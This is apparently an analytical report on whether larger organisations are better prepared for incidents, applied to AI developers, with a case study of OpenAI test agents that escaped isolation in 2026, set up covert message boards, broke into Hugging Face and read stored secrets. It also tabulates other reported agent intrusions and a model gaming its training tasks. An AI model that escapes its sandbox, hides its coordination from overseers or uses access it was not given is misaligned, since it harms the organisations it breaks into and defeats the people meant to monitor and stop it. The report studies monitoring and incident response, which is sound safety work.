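In *Determinants Of Business Disaster Preparedness In Two U.S. Metropolitan Areas* (working paper 1995, journal version 1997), Dahlhamer and D'Souza compared 737 businesses in and around Memphis with 1,079 in and around Des Moines. Des Moines had just been through the floods of 1993, while Memphis lies near a major earthquake zone but had seen no recent disaster on that scale. In both places, preparedness was related to the size of the business, its earlier experience of disaster and whether it owned its premises. Size was the strongest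 predictor in both, according to Han and Nigg (2011) in *The Influences of Business and Decision Makers’ Characteristics on Disaster Preparedness*.

Han and Nigg analysed the center's survey of Santa Cruz County, which the Loma Prieta earthquake had hit hard in 1989. In 1997 researchers mailed questionnaires to 3,075 businesses and got 933 back. Each firm scored one point for each of 17 measures it had taken, such as storing water, buying earthquake insurance, writing an emergency plan or holding a drill. The average score was 5.6, up from 3.5 before the earthquake.

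Larger firms had taken more of these measures, after allowing for their score before the earthquake, their finances, their industry and the owner's view of the risk. How many more is unclear, because Han and Nigg describe size as the actual number of full-time employees and give it a coefficient of 0.375. Taken literally, this would mean that 50 extra employees were associated with almost 19 extra measures, on a list of 17. Han and Nigg probably used the logarithm of the number of employees. If it was the natural logarithm, a firm ten times as large had taken about 0.9 more measures. Losing one utility in the earthquake, such as electricity or water, was associated with 0.47 more, so losing two would have been associated with about the same increase as being ten times larger.

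Firms in better financial condition had prepared less, by about 0.6 measures for each step on a three-step scale from "in trouble" to "good or excellent". Han and Nigg suggest overconfidence may be the reason. It is also possible that the firms that suffered most in 1989 prepared more and were still short of money eight years later, although the analysis partly allowed for damage. Either way, size and wealth seem to relate to preparedness differently, and a profitable AI developer should not be assumed ready just because it could afford to prepare.

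The scoring also favours large firms for a reason that has little to do with how organised they are. One of the 17 measures was learning first aid. If each employee has a 5 per cent chance of having learned it, a firm of five has a 23 per cent chance of including someone who has, and a firm of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. Most checklists have this problem, including those for AI developers, because a company with many teams can truthfully say that it has a tested rollback even if only one team has one.

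The sample also has a gap, because the researchers removed businesses that had closed before the survey. Small firms that the earthquake had ruined therefore could not report how well they had prepared.

### Talking and acting

In *Adoption of Hazard Adjustments by Large and Small Organizations*, Sadiq (2011) tested whether large organisations merely hold more meetings about disasters than small ones, using a 2006 survey of public, private and non-profit organisations in the Memphis area. Of the 733 organisations that received a questionnaire, 227 answered. Sadiq separated three passive measures, all discussions in meetings, from seven active ones, and counted organisations with at least 20 employees as large.

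| Measure taken in the past year | Up to 19 employees | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a possible disaster in a meeting | 44% | 74% |
| Discussed long-term recovery in a meeting | 17% | 51% |
| Assessed its vulnerability or likely losses | 34% | 60% |
| Held disaster training or workshops | 12% | 55% |
| Brought in outside experts | 8% | 33% |
| Strengthened part of a building | 10% | 28% |

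Large organisations had taken an average of 3.36 of the seven active measures and 2.03 of the three passive ones, compared with 1.39 and 1.00 for small organisations. The relative gap was, if anything, wider for the active measures.

The gap did not come only from very small organisations. When Sadiq moved the dividing line to 100 employees, the averages for active measures were 3.92 and 1.98. The two comparisons imply an average of roughly 2.5 for organisations with 20 to 99 employees, which falls between the averages for the smallest and largest organisations. But only 14 organisations had 500 or more employees, so the survey provides little evidence on whether a developer with 5,000 staff is better prepared than one with 1,000.

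Sadiq relied on organisations' own reports, and those that had done more to prepare may have been more willing to respond. A five-person firm that discusses what to do in a tornado over lunch may also not count that as a workshop.

### Specialists and parent companies

A larger organisation can afford a risk manager. Sadiq and Graham, in *Organizational Risk Perception of Disasters*, used the same Memphis survey to examine how much difference this makes. About 44 per cent of the organisations had a risk manager, and those that did had on average 2.06 more of the ten measures in place, after controlling for size, industry and several other factors.

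After that, each step up an 11-category size scale still went with 0.49 more measures, so having a risk manager went with about as many extra measures as being four categories larger. This is encouraging for small developers, since hiring one specialist is much easier than growing that much. But Sadiq and Graham acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because an organisation that already does a lot about risk has more reason to hire someone to manage it. They also note that a risk manager may be too far from an organisation's main work to have much influence.

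Belonging to a larger organisation may also help, though the evidence is mixed. Organisations with a single location had taken 1.3 fewer measures than those that were part of a franchise or chain. An earlier study of chemical companies in 18 American communities had found more preparation among firms that belonged to national companies, and its researchers thought this was largely because headquarters required it. Han and Nigg, however, found no significant difference in Santa Cruz. This matters for AI because several leading developers are parts of very large companies.

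### Asking the employees

The leaders who usually fill in readiness questionnaires may be too optimistic. Glenn (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, reports that 94 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses in a national survey believed they would recover from a disaster, while 26 per cent had a disaster plan. At least 68 per cent therefore expected to recover without one. A firm can recover without a plan, but this gap is a reason to ask someone other than its leaders.

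Sadiq and Graham (2016), in *Exploring the Predictors of Organizational Preparedness for Natural Disasters*, surveyed 2,008 employees across the United States rather than organisations' leaders. They argued that leaders have an incentive to overstate their preparations and that surveys of leaders suffer from low response rates and selection bias. Size was again a consistent predictor of preparedness, so the earlier results do not seem to be due entirely to exaggeration by managers at large firms.

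Some employees, such as warehouse workers, may never have heard of a plan that head office keeps. That could make employees' answers a better measure of readiness to respond to incidents, since a plan that staff don't know about is unlikely to help them.

Sadiq and Graham also measured size differently, using the size of the facility where the employee worked. This is probably more relevant in an emergency than the size of the whole company. An AI developer with 3,000 staff in San Francisco and 40 in London might be well prepared during the Californian day but have few staff available to respond at other times.

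These studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Variations in public and private employees' perceptions of organizational preparedness* (Sadiq and Tyler, 2016) cites seven studies for a consistently strong link between size and preparedness. Three use the Disaster Research Center's surveys, and the other four appear to use the 2006 survey of Memphis. The national survey of employees is valuable partly because it is separate from these surveys.

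### Response plans for cyber incidents

Cybersecurity shows a similar pattern. In the British government's 2024 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 22 per cent of all businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 55 per cent of medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees) and 73 per cent of larger ones. More than a quarter of the larger businesses had no plan, even though cyberattacks are far more common than earthquakes.

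Large businesses were also more likely to have identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months (74 per cent, compared with half of all businesses). They have more accounts for an attacker to try, are more attractive targets, and probably notice more of what happens to them, so the higher figure doesn't show that they defend themselves badly.

### Preparation without performance

These results on size all concern preparation. None of the researchers measured how quickly large or small organisations noticed an emergency, stopped the damage or warned the people affected.

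*Predicting long-term business recovery from disaster* (Webb, Tierney and Dahlhamer, 2002) is the closest thing to a test of performance. It used two Disaster Research Center surveys of businesses, one after the Loma Prieta earthquake and one after Hurricane Andrew, and found that businesses' level of preparedness did not predict their long-term recovery. Recovery over several years depends heavily on customers and the local economy, so this result is a poor guide to the first hours of an incident. It still gives some reason to doubt that a higher score on a checklist means a better outcome.

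Capacity may be a more useful measure than headcount. In the survey of coroners' offices, Gershon and colleagues found that offices able to handle at least 25 deaths within 48 hours had 5.65 times the odds of a high score for operational capabilities. No other factor was more strongly linked to that score. The result is partly circular, because being able to handle many deaths is itself a capability. But an assessor can ask about an office's limit and check it, and that limit bears directly on whether the office could cope.

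### Size, rules and authority

When an organisation grows, its rules and its distribution of authority usually change too. Pugh and colleagues, whose research became known as the Aston studies after their university in Birmingham, measured this across 52 organisations in and around the city. In a 1969 paper, *The Context of Organization Structures*, they related the scales they had published the year before to each organisation's circumstances. Size had a correlation of about 0.7 with the structuring of activities, which includes specialised jobs, standard procedures and written rules. Its correlation with centralisation was about −0.4, so larger organisations tended to push decisions down to lower levels. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship and −1 is a perfect reversal.)

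Organisational size was measured as the logarithm of the number of employees, which treats growth from 300 to 3,000 as equal to growth from 3,000 to 30,000. This makes sense if hiring the first few hundred employees forces a company to write things down and later hiring changes it less.

A large AI developer has more people than a small one, is likely to have more written procedures, and probably delegates more decisions. If it contains an incident faster, any of these differences could be the reason.

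Researchers can partly separate them with a partial correlation, which measures the link between two things after removing what a third can predict about each. Suppose size and readiness have a correlation of 0.5, and formalisation has a correlation of 0.6 with both. Then the link between size and readiness with formalisation held constant is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22.

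Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Size alone accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in readiness, and for about 5 per cent of the variation that formalisation leaves unexplained.

The drop has two possible explanations. Companies may write more procedures as they grow, and those procedures may make them readier. Size would then matter, but a small developer could get much of the benefit by writing good procedures without growing. Alternatively, a confounder such as regulation may push companies of a certain size both to write procedures and to prepare. The calculation gives 0.22 in either case, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

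Even 0.22 may be too high if the measure of formalisation is crude. Suppose a fifth of the variation in formalisation scores is random error. Formalisation's true correlations with size and readiness would then be about 0.67, and the remaining link between size and readiness would fall to 0.09. This much error is quite plausible, since some researchers have measured formalisation with a single question.

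The 0.5 in the example is also high, since Sadiq's comparison of active measures implies a correlation of about 0.38 between readiness and having at least 20 employees. With the same assumed links to formalisation, only 0.03 would remain. Nobody measured formalisation in Memphis, so this is not a finding, but it shows that written procedures could easily account for the whole pattern.

A small remaining link would be very hard to detect among AI developers. A researcher needs about 29 companies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.22 with the same chance takes about 160, far more than the number of companies that build the most capable models.

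### What size means for an AI developer

Disaster researchers measure an organisation's size by its number of employees. For a restaurant or a bank branch, that number is a reasonable guide both to what could go wrong and to who could help. For an AI developer, the scale of what could go wrong can be out of proportion to the number of people who could help. The table compares two invented companies.

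| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the whole company | 150,000 | 2,500 |
| Employees who work on AI models | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Annual revenue | $250 billion | $15 billion |
| AI agents running at night | 40,000 | 12,000 |
| Qualified responders on duty at night | 4 | 6 |
| Agents per responder | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Developer A has 60 times as many staff as Developer B, but far fewer responders per agent at night. If each agent sets off one alert per 1,000 hours of running and each alert takes 20 minutes to check, Developer B's responders would each get two alerts an hour, or 40 minutes of work. Developer A's would each get ten, or more than three hours of work every hour, and would have to ignore most of them. Under these assumptions, one responder can cover at most 3,000 agents, and waits become long well before that limit.

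A developer can raise the limit by using AI models to sort the alerts, which further weakens the link between headcount and capacity. This could help small developers most. But a model that checks a similar model may have the same blind spots, and someone still has to decide what to do about the alerts it passes on.

Revenue is a weaker guide because it reflects both what a company could spend on responders and how much business an outage would interrupt. Computing power mainly indicates how much could go wrong, because a developer with more chips can run more agents and larger training runs. Both relate to the possible harm, so lawmakers have reason to use them as thresholds for deciding whom to regulate, but that does not make them measures of readiness.

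How relevant the number of safety staff is to readiness depends on what those staff do. A hundred researchers who study how models represent concepts may include nobody who is on call, knows how to stop a run or has permission to do it. The number of people who could join a response within 15 minutes at the worst hour of the week would be far more informative. Companies could publish that figure, especially as a range, without revealing much to an attacker.

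Growth may matter as much as size. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of its employees were not there for the previous year's incidents. If the rota reflects that mix, there is about a one in four chance that two randomly chosen responders were both there. The developer would be larger, but its responders would know each other less well.

### The size hypothesis and the published scores

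Published scores give little support to the idea that larger AI developers are readier for safety incidents. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave their highest marks for safety frameworks to Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had more than a few thousand employees. Google DeepMind and Meta scored lower, though Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024 and Meta had about 74,000.

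Among the five leading Western developers, the rank correlation between headcount and score is either 0 or −0.4, depending on whether Anthropic or xAI counts as the smaller company. With only five companies, neither figure is close to statistical significance. But if size were as dominant here as it seems to be among businesses in Memphis, we would expect a positive correlation.

Scores for escalation procedures do not track company size either. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the lowest scorers, along with the much smaller Cohere. Nvidia, also very large, did well. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest companies, got the same grade as the much smaller Z.ai.

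The scores are somewhat unfair to large companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose general security procedures may not appear in their AI frameworks. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, but a company of its size would have an internal audit department anyway. The scores may therefore reflect how much each company has written specifically about AI, which is easier for a small developer that works only on AI.

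Small developers can also perform well. Hugging Face, a far smaller company than OpenAI, stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before it knew whose agents they were. That is one case, and a small company that missed a similar intrusion might never have appeared in the news.

The readiness of an AI unit inside a very large company depends heavily on whether it can use the parent's resources. A security team of several hundred people elsewhere in the company is little help to the engineer on call if she doesn't know how to reach it, or if its members don't have permission to access the training cluster. An assessor could test this by asking the unit, at night and without warning, to bring in one of the parent's specialists, and recording how long it takes until that person can see the logs.

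## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to find out. It already had an incident plan, on-call staff and several warnings, so the case is a good test of how much such preparations achieve. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives only the company's side but includes enough exact times to measure some of the delays.

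### Signals and decisions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without direct internet access, but agents in earlier training runs had already got around both restrictions in May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people decided |
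|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | No decision reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | They take the service offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
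| 7 July | Repairs are in place | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and move through them | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by unknown AI agents | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A new alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the tests |
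| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare evidence and establish the link |
| 21 July | | OpenAI makes a public statement |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The team that noticed the problem in late May had seen the two behaviours that later made the intrusion possible. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

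The responders on 27 June found that agents were using an internal service both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run, which leaves it unclear who made the decision. The staff may have had the authority to stop the run and seen no need, or they may have been advising someone else.

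The response on 5 July was much firmer. Within about five and a half hours of opening a security incident, responders had a rebuilt service online. They kept a copy of the old service's storage and told its supplier about the flaw the next day. But they seem to have treated the event mainly as a break-in to a piece of software, and the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. On-call staff had come across the board eight days earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the board existed, or what the agents' communication meant.

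The restart on 7 July may have been the most damaging decision. While the tests were off, OpenAI could have read the stored messages and worked out what the agents had been doing. Instead, agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), and they had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, about five in the morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

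### Measuring the delays

In the table below, recognition means the moment on 20 July when OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind the intrusion.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First observation to recognition | 55 days |
| First security alert to recognition | 23 days |
| Start of the compromise to recognition | 9 days |
| Alert on 19 July to the first stopped tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
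| Recognition to public statement | 1 day |
| Recognition to the end of the model's training | 5 days |
| Recognition to full technical report | 37 days |

The first 46 of the 55 days came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI did not overlook a break-in for the whole period. Those 46 days are better understood as the time it had to prevent one. The alert on 27 June left OpenAI 14 days to do so, and the alert on 5 July left six.

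The nine-day figure is the time OpenAI took to detect the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That seems fair, given that Hugging Face had ended the intrusion a week before OpenAI recognised it.

OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, but it took longer to give details. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying that the investigation was still under way.

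Containment was also slower than notification. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model's family was shut down, but OpenAI did not stop the last training and use of the model itself until 25 July. On 28 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. The next day it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. OpenAI probably lacked a complete list of running copies, since it had to search for them. It has since begun building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

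### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face acted sooner than OpenAI, with less information. Its security system uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company removed the intruder, closed the routes it had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It published this account on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it still did not know which model had attacked it.

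The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Their last recorded action there was at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Containment therefore took at most about 58 hours.

Hugging Face later published a more detailed account, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. 11 July was a Saturday, and the company cut off the intruder's access on the Monday. Its later fixes included paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been thin.

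Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that it could run on its own machines, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it. The Future of Life Institute's survey question on emergencies did not cover this kind of preparation.

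The two companies might have linked the intrusion to OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face's disclosure described an attacker apparently built on a tool for security research, and OpenAI was running security tests with agents that had already broken out of their limits. Yet when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, OpenAI could have learned of it three days earlier by asking whether the investigation had found any link to its systems. An AI developer that hears of an intrusion by unknown agents should probably first check whether its own agents were responsible.

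### Plans, command and size

A single case can disprove the claim that an organisational feature is always enough or necessary, but it can't show how much difference the feature makes, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have handled the same warnings if it had been structured differently.

OpenAI's case shows that a formal plan and an on-call rota are not enough. The company had told the Future of Life Institute by December 2025 that it had both, along with escalation thresholds. They were still of some use, since staff investigated on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which all fell on weekends.

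OpenAI's plan may have lacked a trigger that fitted the event. OpenAI writes that the agents' behaviour did not clearly fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which isolated agents were communicating would have applied on 27 June. Alternatively, the plan may have contained a suitable trigger that staff did not follow. OpenAI has not published the plan, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

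The evidence on centralised command is more mixed. A commander who received every report about the agents could have connected the observation from May, the alert from June and the damage found in July. But the people closest to the agents noticed the problem first, and perhaps they only needed the power to stop the run themselves. The first explanation fits the known facts better. On-call staff considered a stop on 27 June and advised against it, so the obstacle seems to have been their understanding of the danger rather than a need for permission.

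That is a stronger argument for bringing information together than for changing who has authority. On 5 July, responders had enough authority to take a shared service offline within hours. The tests still resumed two days later, while the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board. Giving those leaders more power would not have helped unless somebody had also told them what other staff knew.

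OpenAI's response was faster and more centralised after 20 July, when teams from across the company reported regularly to senior executives. But by then everyone knew the incident was serious, which would speed up almost any organisation's response.

Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, detected and stopped the intrusion first, so a good response does not require a large staff. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had to notice an outsider in its own systems, while OpenAI had to notice forbidden hacking by agents it had told to hack. As the victim, Hugging Face also had more reason to look. OpenAI does seem to have had better weekend cover, as one would expect from its size, but its weekend staff did not recognise what they were seeing.

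The advice of 27 June may have seemed more reasonable that day than it does in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff handled in May and June. If there were hundreds and almost all were harmless, letting the run continue was understandable, and the fault lay more in a system that left the decision to whoever was on call. The advice is much harder to defend if there were only three or four. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, but the published timeline does not confirm it.

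### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI accepts that its response was part of the problem. Its technical report states that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, says that they "should have", and lists weaknesses in escalation among the causes of the incident.

OpenAI is expanding its AI Safety Incident Response Plan to include a procedure for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. It describes this as centralising its response. The table lists the main changes alongside the problems they might have prevented.

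| Change | Earlier problem | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers graded by severity, for behaviour such as crossing a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents | The signals in May and June did not fit an existing category | Where the line between the grades lies |
| A clearer list of the teams that must take part | Separate teams each knew part of the story | Whether one person commands them |
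| Stated decision rights for pausing, isolating systems, notifying others and restarting | Nobody outside knows who decided on 27 June or 7 July | Who holds each right |
| A pause if staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | The run continued after the alert on 27 June | Which alerts count as serious |

The 30-minute rule is the most important of these because it makes pausing the default after a serious alert. Staff can let a run continue only if they have firm evidence of a false alarm, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop the run. Responders traced the 27 June alert to real activity by the agents, so it was not a false alarm. If OpenAI had classed it as serious, the new rule would have called for a pause even though staff thought the activity harmless.

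On 19 July, the rule might have led to a pause by 13:03, four and a half hours before the real one and an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This rough estimate counts from 12:03. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and they then have up to 30 minutes to dismiss the alert. However, the rule belongs to a new system that monitors models' reasoning, and a different tool raised the alert that day. OpenAI also writes that staff are "expected" to pause, so the rule still depends on people who may be asleep or unsure. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

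False alarms could weaken this rule, as they can any precise trigger. OpenAI has not published how often its monitors raise false alarms or how often staff have paused something since the rule began.

When OpenAI described its new procedure in August, much of it was not yet in place. The 30-minute rule was in effect, but the company was still developing the framework for triggers and identifying which teams must take part. OpenAI's handling of incidents since then is better evidence of how well the procedure works than the August description.

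### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests, so the gap was partly the result of a decision about where to use them.

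The estimate comes from a retrospective test in which OpenAI ran monitors over records of the incident to see what they would have flagged. This is better evidence than a promise because it uses the agents' real behaviour. But OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the tested monitor includes those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect agents that misbehave in a new way.

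The estimate also doesn't account for what staff would have done after being paged. They had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests were running again by 8 July. A third alert would have prevented the intrusion only if somebody had acted on it within the day.

OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by testing the monitor on incidents it did not use to design the monitor, and by publishing the false alarms along with the successes. To test the monitor and the staff on duty together, it could also hide recordings of misbehaving agents among ordinary test runs without warning the staff, and measure how long they take to order a pause.

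### The limits of the outside inquiry

Outsiders have examined what the agents did much more closely than what OpenAI's staff did. The main inquiry produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two but invited them back twice and gave them more data. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, relying heavily on AI to read them, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

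The inquiry's seven agreed questions were all about the models and the test, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Its scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it. Their work therefore does not help explain the advice of 27 June or the restart on 7 July.

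OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It explains that agents first gained administrator control of the internal service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those limits are sensible for a study of the attack but too narrow for a study of the response, because they leave out the observation in May and the week before the alert on 19 July.

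During that missing week, agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cited in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up lasting copies of themselves there, though he doubts they did. OpenAI's report covers the week only briefly.

The researchers could describe the terms of their work freely, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings and regard the access as a good precedent. This candour makes them easier to trust on the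 seven questions, but a company that sets the dates and controls the redactions can still keep its own mistakes out of the report.

In reply to the charge that nobody checked its conduct, OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings and that a safety committee of its board oversaw the review. However, CrowdStrike was an expert assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. OpenAI also says that the technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and that a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents is continuing.

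In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning and concluded, "That's not the full report we need." This is the most serious gap for anyone studying the response. A few sentences from the on-call staff about why they let the run continue would help to show whether OpenAI most needed a clearer trigger, better information or more authority for the people on duty.

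Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a good deal, and Platformer notes that no rule required it to reveal so much. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, warned in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz) that companies may hide problems if they expect disclosure to bring automatic punishment.

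Axios reported that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators may still learn from those documents whom the internal team told in May and who approved the restart in July.

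## How quickly developers handled other incidents

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face on the day it found out. Most of the other recorded incidents went unnoticed for far longer. Their dates are incomplete, but they help to separate how long a developer takes to find an incident from how long it then takes to tell anyone.

### What happened and when

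| Incident | Event | Found | Contained | Those affected told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: over-agreeable update to GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April, from user feedback and internal signals | Rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours | With the public | By 29 April |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal in Australia | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August, in a search of old records | Unclear | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
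| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September 2026, by outside researchers |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | April 2026 onwards | 23–24 July, in a search of old records | The runs ended unnoticed; all such tests stopped on 23 July | 27 July, except one organisation it could not reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August, while preparing records for METR | The run ended unnoticed | By 9 September | 9 September |
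| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July 2026 | About 28 September | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: model tested by the UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | By the institute | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta: intrusion during a test | Unclear | After 21 July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | August 2026 |
| Google: intrusions into three companies | May 2026 | Probably July | Unclear | Unclear | September 2026, after a newspaper asked |

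The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates both the breach and its discovery a day earlier, probably because of time zones.

The July date for Google is an inference. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and told them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. These accounts can both be right if Google learned of the breach in July.

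### Who found them

The fastest response in the table was OpenAI's to its over-agreeable GPT-4o update, which it finished releasing on a Friday. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, twice the limit in the Future of Life Institute's survey question. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but other tests looked good and OpenAI went ahead.

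Anthropic caught a different problem early in February 2026, when staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. The decision resembles the one facing the engineer at 2:40 in the morning, and it shows that a developer will sometimes give up days of expensive work.

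In both cases the fault showed up in what the model wrote for its users or in its training tasks. The intrusions happened in automated tests, where a company may have hundreds of thousands of runs and read few of them. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that had found three incidents by the next day. All three happened in an outside partner's test environments, which Anthropic and the partner wrongly believed were offline.

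In an opinion piece in DT Next, a former OpenAI safety employee writes that Anthropic and Meta noticed their incidents only after OpenAI's became public. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs and found the Medicare breach.

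Victims rarely noticed these incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected anything, and neither had the Australian government. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an official investigation will examine why. Hugging Face did notice, and a public software library was a partial exception. The library's automatic checks removed a malicious package that an Anthropic model had uploaded, but this took about an hour, and 15 systems had installed the package by then.

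SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered the incident when they came across roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the researchers published. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

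### What a search of old records can show

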